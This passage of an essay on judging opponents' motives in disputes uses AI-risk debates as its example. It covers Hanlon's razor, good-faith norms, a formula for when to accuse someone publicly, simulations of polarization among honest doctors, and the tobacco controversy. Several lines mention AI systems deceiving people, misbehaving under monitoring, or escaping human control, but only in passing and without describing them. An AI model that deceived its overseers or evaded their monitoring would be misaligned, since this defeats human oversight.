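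They suggest that the good motives in the new stories were more extreme than the bad ones, which hid the effect. That doesn't fit well with the analysis, which already adjusted for extremeness. If the adjustment was good enough to rule out extremeness as the cause of the effect in the old stories, it should also have kept extremeness from hiding the effect in the new ones. So the evidence for a general worst-motive fallacy is modest. There is stronger evidence that people expect others to behave worse than they would themselves, since that finding held up across the larger set of stories.

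The participants may not have made a mistake, either. A politician who has even considered tricking people out of their votes has shown something about her character, and expecting the worst of her may be sensible. Wanting a higher share price is much weaker evidence of bad character.

People can judge mixed motives harshly even when they know what the motives are. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that people judge someone who acts out of both generosity and commercial interest as less ethical than someone who acts out of commercial interest alone. If the same is true of companies, one that does safety research partly for publicity could get more blame than one that does none and admits it only wants money.

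### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is a popular rule for correcting harsh judgments: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In Ballantyne and Ditto's sharper version, when either malice or stupidity could plausibly explain someone's error, people should never blame a moral defect if a defect in knowledge or reasoning is enough to explain it. They count greed, pride and prejudice as malice. Their "stupidity" includes bad luck, so it covers a brilliant scientist who has trusted the wrong colleague.

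Suppose an AI company publishes a safety test with a serious error. Under the sharpened rule, a critic should first ask whether the error could have been an honest mistake, and accuse the staff of rigging the test only if it couldn't have been.

The case for Hanlon's razor is that people blame malice too often, so a rule that pushes them the other way should make their judgments more accurate. Ballantyne and Ditto are willing to grant the premise, but they aren't convinced of the conclusion. They think the razor would improve accuracy across the board only if stupidity were more common than malice in real disputes, and they doubt that it is. When two people disagree, one of them may not be mistaken at all. Some errors come from malice, and others from malice and stupidity together. For example, President Nixon's order to burgle the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist was plausibly both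 wicked and stupid.

The razor could help even if malice were more common, so that objection isn't quite right. Suppose malice explains 60 errors out of 100, and people blame it for 90, including all of those 60. They are wrong 30 times. If the razor leads them to drop 20 unfounded accusations, they will be wrong only 10 times. But if they drop 20 accusations at random, about 13 of those will have been correct, and they will be wrong about 37 times instead of 30. So the razor improves accuracy only if people can tell which accusations to drop, and Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that this is the skill people really need.

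People can also exploit Hanlon's razor. If everyone prefers to blame stupidity, a dishonest person has a reason to look stupid. Ballantyne and Ditto state this as a cynical rule: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." For example, a company that had hidden an alarming test result could claim that someone had misplaced the file.

Perhaps the razor is worth using even if it doesn't make people more accurate, because it makes them easier to talk to. *Why Disagreement Obstructs Constructive Dialogue* (2014), a psychology dissertation from the University of Minnesota, gives this some support. It reports that attributing bad moral motives to opponents got in the way of discussion, beyond any effect of thinking them less able. But Ballantyne and Ditto point out that people may blame their opponents for being stupid. A campaigner might accept that an executive has never understood the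 arguments about losing control of AI, and then be furious that he hasn't bothered to.

Anyone who applies the razor also assumes that the other person is wrong. A campaigner who decides that the executive is confused rather than greedy is being generous about the executive's character, but hasn't asked whether he might be right. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest a second rule, that people should seriously examine their own motives and competence before finding fault with anyone else's.

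### Assuming good faith, or assuming bad

Joe Biden has recommended leaving motives out of disputes altogether. Ballantyne and Ditto retell a story he told in a 2015 speech. As a young senator in the 1970s, he was disgusted when a colleague, Jesse Helms, argued against a bill to protect disabled people, and complained that Helms didn't care about them. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after reading about him in a newspaper. Mansfield said that it was always appropriate to question another man's judgment but never his motives, "because you simply don't know his motives".

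The story only partly supports Mansfield's rule. Biden was wrong about Helms, but he found that out by learning something Helms had done. That suggests people can sometimes learn a bit about each other's motives by looking at conduct instead of guessing from a vote.

Wikipedia's guideline on assuming good faith is less absolute than Mansfield's rule, because editors can stop presuming good intentions when there is obvious evidence to the contrary. Wikipedia's essay *Assume the assumption of good faith*, which is contributors' opinion and not official policy, defines bad faith as deliberately trying to disrupt the project, for example by vandalizing a page. Honest mistakes, misinformation, poor judgment and getting too emotional don't count. An editor can therefore tell another that he is wrong, or even that he has done harm, while still assuming good faith.

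The essay also warns against using the rule to silence people. In one example, Bill wonders whether an article deserved its special status and whether something is wrong with how editors choose such articles. Steve tells him to assume good faith because nobody is trying to sabotage the site, though Bill never suggested that anybody was. An AI executive who answered a question about missing test results by asking for good faith would be making the same mistake.

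Wikipedia's guideline to assume good faith suits the site because it keeps a public record of edits, so evidence of vandalism is easy to find. But much of what happens inside an AI company is hidden from the public, so a listener who assumed good faith until there was obvious evidence against it might never stop, however the company behaved.

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Zack Davis argues that the presumption of good faith is wrong, because hidden motives are everywhere and lasting disagreements are a sign of them. If two friends disagree about the day of a concert and one has just checked the website, the other gives way at once, because both only want the right answer. Most arguments that people care about don't end like that, so Davis infers that the people in them also want something else.

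He imagines a factory owner who wants to build on some wetlands and an environmentalist who wants to stop him. The regulator can protect birds but not wetlands, so they argue about whether the factory's fumes make birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer, and the public ends up with worse information about birds.

Some arguments about AI are probably like this, but a lasting disagreement isn't enough to show that someone has hidden motives. A commenter on the post replied that many disagreements last because people start from different assumptions. Ana and Tom disagreed about the quality of a study on deceptive AI, though both reasoned perfectly and had no stake in the answer. The disagreement about the concert is also unusually easy to settle, because there is a website to check.

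Davis's practical advice is better than his argument for it. If hidden motives are normal, finding one is no reason to exclude somebody from the discussion. He recommends that people normally stick to the argument and treat motives as off topic, which is different from presuming good motives. If someone keeps dodging the point, critics can bring up motive, but they should name a specific one. A person mostly can't answer the charge "You're arguing in bad faith", but they can answer "I think you're citing this study because you want the new data center built somewhere else."

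### Does bad faith require intent?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, argued that being able to presume good intentions is a valuable public good, and that people use it up when they attack each other's intentions. He was talking about small, high-trust communities, and he accepted that well-meaning people can do great harm.

In *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, Ben Hoffman (2017) replied that Soares had left out a case between wanting to deceive people and making an honest mistake. Suppose a company tests many versions of an advertisement and keeps whichever attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. Nobody has decided to lie, but nothing in the process favors true statements, so the version it keeps may well be false. Hoffman calls this bad intent, and thinks outsiders can recognize it from the company's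 public behavior. When staff at charities he had criticized for misleading the public assured him that they had never met secretly to agree on lies, he thought this was irrelevant.

Hoffman also thinks that people wouldn't be so quick to suspect bad intent if it were rare, because evolution should have made their social instincts fairly accurate. Walmsley and O'Madagain give a good answer to this. Evolution favors the less harmful mistake, and trusting a crook can do far more harm than avoiding an honest stranger. An instinct to suspect bad intent could therefore be useful even if it were wrong nine times out of ten.

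A commenter told Hoffman that saying bad things about competitors is a typical human strategy, and that accusations of bad faith are especially tempting because they need so little evidence. The commenter asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he asked of others, and Hoffman cheerfully admitted that he hadn't.

In ordinary English, bad faith seems to require intent. Dictionaries define it in terms of dishonesty or deliberate deception. A woman selling her house can want a high price and make no effort to help the buyer discover what it is worth, and she is still in good faith as long as she doesn't lie about the roof. We also talk about good-faith mistakes, which would be very rare if an unconscious bias were enough for bad faith.

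The definitions classify the same conduct differently. Suppose an AI company tries ten descriptions of its chatbot's safety on customers and keeps the most reassuring one, which is misleading, though nobody at the company has noticed. Hoffman would see bad intent. Davis would probably see bad faith, because the company presents the description as information but chose it to make sales. Under a definition that requires intent, or under the Wikipedia essay's definition, the company is not acting in bad faith.

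Everyone should discount the description equally, whichever definition of "bad faith" they prefer. But most people hear the term as an accusation of lying, so a critic who doesn't mean that should instead say that the company chooses its words by how well they sell, which would be clearer and easier to prove.

People who think AI could kill everyone had a similar disagreement online. Some wanted to call the staff of AI companies evil. They argued that ordinary people judge other people rather than abstract risks, and won't believe in a danger if those who warn about it stay on friendly terms with those who create it. They also argued that years of polite persuasion had failed to slow the companies down.

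Their critics replied that people can do terrible things without being terrible people, and that a word like "evil" is hard to take back and drives away staff who might have changed their minds. Some of them thought it was fairer to accuse the staff of negligence or willful ignorance, because many of the staff had never seriously considered whether their work was dangerous. One Anthropic employee thought their work made a disaster less likely, but saw about a 25% chance that the work was a terrible mistake.

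"Evil" is a poor description of someone like that. "Negligent" may be accurate, depending on how carefully the employee arrived at the 25%, which an outsider can at least ask about. A charge of negligence also doesn't require insincerity. An engineer who sincerely believes his untested bridge is safe is still negligent, and so is a campaigner whose sincere but careless alarm persuades a government to ban a useful medical system. But in both cases the critic has to show that the danger was real and that a careful person would have looked into it. People who work at AI companies often dispute the danger.

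### When to accuse someone in public

Suppose a listener has to choose between publicly accusing a speaker of lying and keeping quiet. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker is insincere, *C1* the cost of accusing an honest person, and *C2* the cost of letting a deception pass. An accusation does harm only if the speaker is honest, so its average cost is (1 - *p*) × *C1*. Silence does harm only if the speaker is lying, so its average cost is *p* × *C2*. The listener should accuse the speaker when

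(1 - *p*) × *C1* < *p* × *C2*, or in other words when *p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*).

Suppose a junior researcher reports a surprising result, and other laboratories will repeat the experiment within a month. A false result would therefore do little damage, but a false accusation of deception could end her career. If the false accusation would be four times as harmful as a missed deception, the threshold for accusing her is a probability of deception of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

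Suppose a company wants to connect an AI system to the power grid, based on tests that nobody else has seen. The company could easily survive a false accusation, but a deception could cause blackouts. If missing a deception would do four times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold for accusing the company is a 20% probability of deception, or 1 / (1 + 4).

A listener who thought there was a 60% chance of insincerity in each case should therefore accuse the company but not the researcher. Accusing the researcher would do an average harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for staying silent. For the company, the average harm would be 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for an accusation and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for silence.

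The two thresholds also require very different amounts of evidence. If the listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is lying, the odds are 1 to 9. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes evidence that is 36 times as likely if he is lying as if he is honest. A private email in which he calls his own claim nonsense might be enough. Reaching 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, takes evidence that is only 2.25 times as likely if he is lying. A financial interest in the claim wouldn't be enough even for that, because most honest people in the AI debate have one too.

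A 20% threshold for accusing someone of lying should still make people uncomfortable. If a listener accuses everyone she thinks is 25% likely to be lying, and her estimates are accurate, three out of four of the people she accuses will be honest.

The formula is also easy to abuse. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might consider it so harmful to miss a false reassurance that the threshold falls practically to zero. Someone who thinks needless fear of AI will delay cures for millions of people could do the same with false warnings. Each would then feel entitled to call the other a liar on almost no evidence.

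They wrongly attribute all the harm from the disaster to keeping quiet. *C2* should include only the harm that an accusation would prevent and a milder response wouldn't. In the power grid example, a regulator could insist on an independent test without accusing anyone. If that would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, *C2* falls from 4 to 0.4, and the threshold for an accusation rises from 20% to 71%.

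People are likely to set *C1* too low as well, because the harm falls mostly on the person they accuse and, if Soares is right, on everyone who relied on the presumption of good intentions. The accuser may even gain an audience. Private wariness does much less harm, so an instinct that works well for deciding whom to lend money to can be a bad guide when deciding whether to accuse someone publicly.

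Checking a claim needs far less evidence than accusing its author of lying. Suppose that letting a false result stand would be twenty times as bad as spending the effort to repeat the junior researcher's experiment, and that repeating it would reliably show whether the result was right. Then the experiment is worth repeating if there is more than a 5% chance that the result is false, whereas an accusation would need an 80% chance that she was lying. The threshold for checking is so low because a check does an honest researcher little harm and might do her some good.

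Checking a result is also worthwhile if it might be false for any reason, including an honest mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the researcher is lying and a 30% chance that she made a mistake should repeat the experiment, and shouldn't call her a liar.

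## How distrust turns disagreement into lasting division

Quietly distrusting someone does less harm than calling them a liar in public, but the harm adds up when a whole community does it. If people stop believing evidence from anyone who disagrees with them, they can stay divided over a question that the evidence would otherwise settle. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses a computer model to show that this can happen even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing.

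### A community of honest doctors

This model is the propagandist model without the propagandist or the policymakers. Doctors test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, though for all they know it could be slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and in each round only doctors whose estimate is above 50% use it. Everyone sees all the results. Doctors who use the old treatment learn nothing from their own patients, because they already know how well it works.

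If the doctors take each other's results at face value and use Bayes' rule, they always end up agreeing, and usually they are right. Sometimes, though, a run of unlucky results puts everyone off the new treatment, and then nobody tests it again.

O'Connor and Weatherall then added distrust. A doctor who hears of a result can't be sure that her colleague really got it, and the further apart their beliefs are, the less sure she is. This isn't silly, because a colleague who seems to have reached the wrong answer may well be careless. To learn from a report she only partly trusts, she uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

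P′(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not E) × P′(not E)

Here H is the hypothesis that the new treatment is better, and E is the result her colleague reports. P stands for her probabilities before the report and P′ for those after it. The rule averages what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her trust in the report is

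P′(E) = 1 - min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 - P(E))

where *d* is the difference between the two doctors' beliefs and *m* sets how fast distrust grows with that difference.

Suppose she thought beforehand that such a result had a 75% chance, her belief differs from her colleague's by *d* = 0.25, and *m* is 2. Then *d* × *m* is 0.5, and her trust in the report is 1 - 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875.

Suppose her confidence in the treatment starts at 50%. It would rise to 60% if she were certain of the result and fall to 20% if she were certain that it hadn't happened. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.55, so she moves half as far as she would have with full trust. In general, she moves by a fraction 1 - *d* × *m* of the full distance, until the fraction reaches zero. When *m* is 2, doctors whose beliefs differ by 0.5 or more ignore each other.

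### How two colleagues drift apart

In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, one doctor's confidence that a new treatment is better than the old one starts at 0.6, and another's starts at 0.3. The new treatment works 60% of the time. The first doctor tries it on ten patients and seven recover, which raises her confidence to 0.88. If the second doctor trusted her fully, his confidence would rise to 0.68 and he would start using the treatment himself. But their starting beliefs differ by 0.3, so with the distrust multiplier *m* set to 2, he moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45.

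Both doctors have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43. Her next result will move him only 14% as far as it should.

He may still come to agree with her. But if he had started at 0.2, the seven recoveries among her patients would have raised him only to 0.27, 0.61 below her. From then on he would ignore her results, however many patients she cured.

### What more distrust does

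O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 doctors. In the version where doctors ignore distant colleagues, 50% of runs across all settings ended in lasting division, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that the exact figures mean little because they depend on which settings the simulations included. The 50% also includes runs in which a single doctor among 20 kept disagreeing with the rest.

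Lasting division requires *m* to be above 1. When *m* is exactly 1, everyone has at least a little influence on everyone else, and the community always agrees eventually. But agreement takes two or three times as long, on average, as without distrust, which could be a serious problem if the decision is urgent.

More distrust also leaves more doctors with the wrong answer. Once some doctors are nearly certain that the new treatment works, anyone whose belief is at least 1/*m* below theirs stops listening to them. If *m* is 1.25, only doctors with beliefs below about 0.19 stop listening, but if *m* is 2, everyone below about 0.49 does. These doctors use only the old treatment, so only the people they ignore could correct them. The believers lose nothing by distrusting the skeptics, because the skeptics have no results from the new treatment to share.

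In a harsher version of the model, doctors treat a report from a colleague whose beliefs are far from their own as evidence *against* the reported result. If the beliefs in the earlier calculation had differed by 0.75 instead of 0.25, the doctor's trust in the report would have been 1 - 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is lower than the 75% chance she gave the result before anyone reported it. Communities of such doctors divide slightly more often, and more of their members tend to end up wrong.

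*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) attributes lasting disagreement among smart people who care about the truth largely to motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what someone already believes. The doctors in the model have neither bias and still end up divided. Real people have both, so these biases may still contribute to their disagreements, but the model suggests that removing them might not be enough.

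### The Lyme disease dispute

O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind a real dispute over Lyme disease. In the mid-1970s the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the tick-borne disease in people around Lyme, Connecticut, who had joint pain, exhaustion and brain fog. Antibiotics greatly helped many of them. But by the 1990s Lyme patients were sending Steere death threats because he had argued that doctors were diagnosing the disease in people who didn't have it and giving them harmful drugs they didn't need.

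The two sides disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether longer courses help. Many patients and the doctors who treat them think both are true, citing studies in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intense treatment. Most physicians cite randomized trials in which long-term antibiotics brought no benefit, and they attribute the symptoms to past damage or other illnesses. Both sides can read all the research, but one thinks its opponents are quacks and the other thinks they serve industry. O'Connor and Weatherall believe that most of the doctors on both sides simply want to help patients.

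The Lyme dispute doesn't fit the model perfectly. Both sides do research, whereas in the model only people who favor the new treatment produce evidence about it. A randomized trial also deserves more weight than a doctor's impressions of her own patients, so some of the discounting may be justified. The model shows that distrust among honest doctors could cause a split like this one, but it doesn't show that distrust caused this one.

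O'Connor and Weatherall suggested asking a neutral group to review the evidence, because each side might listen to people whose views were closer to its own. The US National Academies have since done something similar, with a committee that they say included people who had lived with lingering symptoms. The committee's report, *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025), found that no treatment had yet been shown to work. It recommended developing treatments for the symptoms while research into their causes continued, which both sides could support without first agreeing on the cause. It's too early to know whether this will rebuild trust. Seven months later, The Sick Times' *HHS hosts event and announces new initiatives for Lyme disease* (2025) still described chronic Lyme as controversial among doctors and reported that patients' advocates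 doubted the government's latest promises.

### How distrust spreads to other topics

People usually disagree about more than one thing. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave the people in their model two unrelated questions and made trust depend on both. They measured disagreement like distance on a map, so two people who differ by 0.3 on one question and 0.4 on the other are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. With *m* at 2, these two would listen to each other a little if either question were the only one, but at a combined distance of 0.5 they don't listen to each other on either.

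Factions form as a result. People who agree on one question tend to agree on the other, more than they would if they judged each separately, even though the questions are unrelated. In one version, half the community was certain of one answer to the first question, and half of the other, before the second question came up. People then tended to split along the same line on the second question, but which half took which view varied from run to run.

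People who already disagree about whether AI could escape human control might similarly divide along the same line over how much water data centers use. An observer might then invent a deep reason why people who fear extinction hold a particular view about water, when they hold it only because of whom they listened to. Weatherall and O'Connor don't claim that all factions arise this way, and shared ideology surely explains some of them. But they cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues that supports part of their account. People were less willing to trust someone who had done well at a task if they thought that person had different politics.

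Discussing more topics doesn't have to make things worse. If people based their trust on the question they agreed about most, each new topic would be another chance to find common ground.

People also decide whom to trust on a new topic by remembering which sources seemed right before. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who check sources against their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased. When that reasoning is weak, even a small bias can badly distort whom they trust.

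Suppose a woman's own judgments about AI have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. She knows this, so she expects even a perfect source to agree with her only slightly, and she takes slight agreement as a sign of quality. Her judgments also have a correlation of 0.05 with what her political side wants to be true. A worthless source that always repeats her side's line will therefore agree with her half as much as a perfect source would, and she will think it fairly accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues found that people who saw a wide range of sources could disagree about as much as people who saw only their own side's.

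### Echo chambers

The doctors in the model see all the evidence, so showing it to them again wouldn't help. Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), explains why. People in an epistemic bubble haven't heard the other side, and hearing it may be enough to change their minds, whereas people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust it. Membership in an echo chamber depends on accepting certain core beliefs, which include reasons to distrust outsiders.

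In Nguyen's example, a cult leader tells his followers that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the followers dismiss the denials and trust the leader more, because he predicted them. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption.

In arguments about AI, a campaigner could tell her supporters that company scientists will call the danger exaggerated because the company pays them to. An investor could tell his followers that safety researchers will call every new model dangerous because their grants depend on it. Both predictions will often come true, but that gives listeners little reason to trust the campaigner or the investor more. A company scientist who sincerely thought the danger exaggerated would say so too. If he is about as likely to say it when he is speaking for money as when he isn't, the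 likelihood ratio is close to 1, and his statement gives the supporters almost no evidence about his motives.

Nguyen suspects that people usually build or maintain echo chambers deliberately, to gain power, but doesn't think the members must be stupid or lazy. A teenager who grew up in one might check every new source carefully against what her parents taught her, and become more wrong with every check. If she had met the outside sources first, the same evidence would probably have led her to a different conclusion. The order of evidence also matters for O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors. A result influences a doctor more if it arrives while he still trusts its source than if it arrives after their views have diverged.

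Distrusting outsiders in advance can also be sensible. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to assume that most people were corrupt and hostile to the truth. So if a group teaches its members to distrust AI companies or AI safety researchers, that doesn't show the group is wrong. Someone has to check whether its accusations are true.

If distrust holds an echo chamber together, a member presumably gets out by starting to trust an outsider. Nguyen describes Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi and who became a young star of white nationalist radio. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners, and Black slowly came to trust him and eventually left the movement. The story is encouraging, but a single case doesn't show how often kindness works.

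### When there is a reason for distrust

Everyone in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is honest, so all the distrust is mistaken. But many speakers in arguments about AI have conflicts of interest, so some distrust of them is reasonable.

In *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020), Zack Davis wrote his own simplified version of the simulation, with three questions, and got factions too. But he disagrees with Weatherall and O'Connor's view that distrusting people with different beliefs is defensible for each person but harmful for the group. He thinks the individuals are just wrong, because their trust doesn't match how trustworthy their colleagues are. That seems right, and it means the remedy depends on how trustworthy the speakers are, since trusting everyone would be just as mistaken if some of them were misleading people.

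O'Connor and Weatherall accept this. The propagandist succeeded because policymakers trusted him fully. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner modeled a community in which one member's results always lean the same way. They found that this member could keep the community from settling on the truth, and that letting the others learn whom to trust helped. A commenter on Davis's post added that if everyone slants the evidence toward what they already believe, distrusting opponents may work better than trusting everybody. So the polarization model is not an argument for trusting AI companies or their critics more.

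It does show that distrust divides people when it depends on whether they already agree with the speaker. Suppose everybody gives a company's safety tests half the usual weight because the company profits from good results. Optimists and pessimists would learn more slowly, but their beliefs would still converge as long as the tests were informative and kept coming. If the optimists accepted the tests in full and the pessimists ignored them, the two groups would drift apart as the doctors did. Every listener can apply the same discount for the speaker's stake, but a discount for disagreement varies with what each listener already believes.

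People can easily think they are discounting a speaker's self-interest when they are really discounting disagreement. A campaigner does this if he dismisses an executive's reassurance because the executive owns shares, but praises the honesty of another executive who owns just as many and gives a warning. An investor who calls the warning marketing and the reassurance expertise is doing the same. The doctors in the model also discount everything a distant colleague reports, even when an enthusiast for the new treatment reports that it failed. Listeners should avoid this mistake, because bad news from an enthusiast deserves extra weight, like the sales director's warning.

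O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's, instead of sources whose opinions differ from one's own. This is a better rule when many groups study the same question independently. It is less useful when one company holds most of the data, because there may be nothing to compare its results with.

The model's skeptical doctors never test the new treatment, and this feature probably does carry over to AI. People who think that losing control of AI is a fantasy seldom run experiments to look for signs of it, so most of the evidence of danger comes from people who already worry, and the skeptics distrust them. Likewise, people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build have little first-hand experience of controlling it, so they depend on evidence from companies they distrust. Another commenter on Davis's post suggested that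 doctors who prefer the old treatment should try the new one once in a while. They trust their own results completely, so this could change their minds when nothing else would. In AI, skeptics could help design and run the tests.

The model's most comforting conclusion, that people who listen to each other even a little will eventually agree, is much less reliable for AI. It depends on new results arriving in every round, and nobody can run repeated trials of whether AI causes human extinction. Even mild distrust might therefore keep people in disagreement for as long as the decision matters. Agreement is more likely on narrower questions, such as how often a monitoring tool catches a misbehaving model, because researchers can keep testing those.

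## What settled controversies show

In many settled scientific disputes, people accused each other of lying, selling out or seeking attention. We now know who was right about the facts, and private documents sometimes show what the speakers believed at the time. Five of these disputes help test how well a listener can judge a claim by judging the person who makes it. Makers of cigarettes and of the chemicals called CFCs reassured the public about real dangers. A doctor warned about a vaccine that was safe, and biologists warned about experiments that proved much safer than they feared. In the dispute over what causes stomach ulcers, most of the experts were wrong but sincere.

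### Smoking and lung cancer

By the end of 1953, several studies had found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients, and one team had given mice tumors by painting them with tobacco tar. The heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to plan a response. On January 4, 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers to announce its formation.

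It is calm and rather reasonable. It grants that doctors "of professional standing" did the mouse experiments, but says that the authorities disagree about what causes lung cancer and that nobody has proved that cigarettes are a cause. The companies say they believe their products are "not injurious to health". They promise to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", advised by scientists with no stake in the industry.

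A charitable reader in 1954 could have accepted most of this. Kessler (2006), the judge who later ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists reached no consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, though the historian Allan Brandt testified that the medical profession had agreed by the 1950s, according to California Healthline's *Medical Historian Testifies on Doubts About Link Between Smoking, Cancer in 1960s*. But the reader couldn't see who was behind the promise of independent research. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes how Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor above it in the Empire State Building.

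Meanwhile, the industry accused the doctors of bad motives. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes E. A. Darr, the head of R. J. Reynolds, saying in 1953 that making "some startling claim" about health was one of the best ways for a doctor to get publicity. Others in the industry called the doctors puritanical zealots. In Britain, a writer in The Spectator felt he had to assure readers, in *Lung cancer and smoking*, that doctors had "no vested interest in one special answer". The suspicion was mostly wrong. Richard Doll, who ran the main British study with Austin Bradford Hill, had expected the cause to be cars or road tar, and he gave up smoking when he saw his own results.

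Suspicion of the tobacco companies was right, but outsiders took about forty years to get good evidence of what executives believed. Researchers published the first study of the industry's internal documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The US government sued in 1999, and the nine-month trial produced almost 14,000 exhibits. Judge Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009 (*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*).

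The appeals judges explained how a court can conclude that a speaker was insincere without direct evidence of what he believed. A company's research may show that smoking is addictive, and memos accepting this may circulate inside the company. If a senior executive then says in public that smoking isn't addictive, a court may infer that he meant to deceive people, even if nobody can prove that he read a particular memo.

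In 1971 the president of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, though his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. William Farone, a scientist who spent eighteen years at the company, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who said that smoking didn't cause disease. He said executives talked about how to respond to the evidence and never questioned whether it was valid. An official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, warned its president that they might be found to be "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

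The tobacco companies argued that their statements about secondhand smoke were good-faith opinions, since scientists had reached no consensus on it before 1986. The D.C. Circuit replied that the companies' own researchers had found the hazards by then. The court seems right to judge sincerity by what the speaker knew rather than by whether experts agreed, since a person can honestly disagree with every expert and can also lie about a question experts haven't settled.

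But the ruling doesn't show that every executive privately believed that cigarettes killed people, because reckless disregard for the truth was enough for fraud. Kessler also rejected the government's accusation that the companies had deliberately held back safer cigarettes they could have made. And some of the industry's statements were too evasive to count as lies. A 1972 Tobacco Institute memo, which SourceWatch quotes from the case, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

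The harm done by trusting the companies is hard to calculate. Cigarette consumption per adult in the United States kept rising until 1963, but nobody knows how many people would have quit if the companies had admitted the danger. In court the companies argued that their denials couldn't have mattered because everybody already knew that smoking was harmful. The judges were not persuaded and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, these appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

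### The case of R. A. Fisher

Ronald Fisher, the most distinguished scientist to doubt that smoking causes cancer, was probably sincere. He had invented much of modern statistics, and he was also a geneticist, a smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) collects his letters and articles on the subject. Its author note lists his medals and professorships but not his work for the industry.

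Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer, but he objected that this didn't show smoking caused it, since the same genes might make some people want to smoke and also make them develop cancer. He cited data on German twins, in which 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of other pairs. This suggested that genes affect whether people smoke. He then reported a second set of twins, including 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart. Only four of those pairs differed in their smoking habits, so the twins probably weren't just copying each other.

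He also emphasized an odd finding in Doll and Hill's early data, that lung cancer patients were *less* likely than other patients to say they inhaled. He wrote that anyone who believed smoking caused cancer should also believe that "inhaling cigarette smoke is a protection". This quickly became an accusation in the British Parliament, where a member asked why the Medical Research Council, which had paid for the research, had "suppressed" the figures on inhaling (Hansard, 1959). The health minister replied that the council had suppressed nothing and that cigarette smokers were much more likely to die of lung cancer whether they inhaled or not.

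Some of Fisher's reasoning was good, and the way to answer it was to check whether genes could explain the figures. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did that in a review in 1959. Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If a share *p1* of smokers and a smaller share *p0* of nonsmokers carry the gene, and carrying it multiplies the risk of cancer by *r*, then smokers should get cancer more often than nonsmokers by a factor of

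(1 + *p1* × (*r* - 1)) / (1 + *p0* × (*r* - 1)).

However large *r* is, this can't exceed *p1* / *p0*. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as nonsmokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of nonsmokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. If 20% of nonsmokers did, at least 180% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. Fisher's twin data suggested that genes influence smoking, but not nearly that strongly.

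Cornfield and his colleagues didn't need to know whether Fisher meant what he said. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, they admitted that questions remained but thought it absurd to refuse to assess the evidence until all of it was in.

Historians still wonder how someone as clever as Fisher got it so wrong. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports that Robert Proctor, who wrote a long and very hostile history of the cigarette industry, suspects Fisher was naive and didn't spread falsehoods on purpose. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, thinks Fisher's consulting and his own smoking may have influenced him, but also blames his unwillingness to look at all the data. Stolley also mentions his dislike of public health campaigns, his pride in his own explanation, and the attention it brought him soon after he retired.

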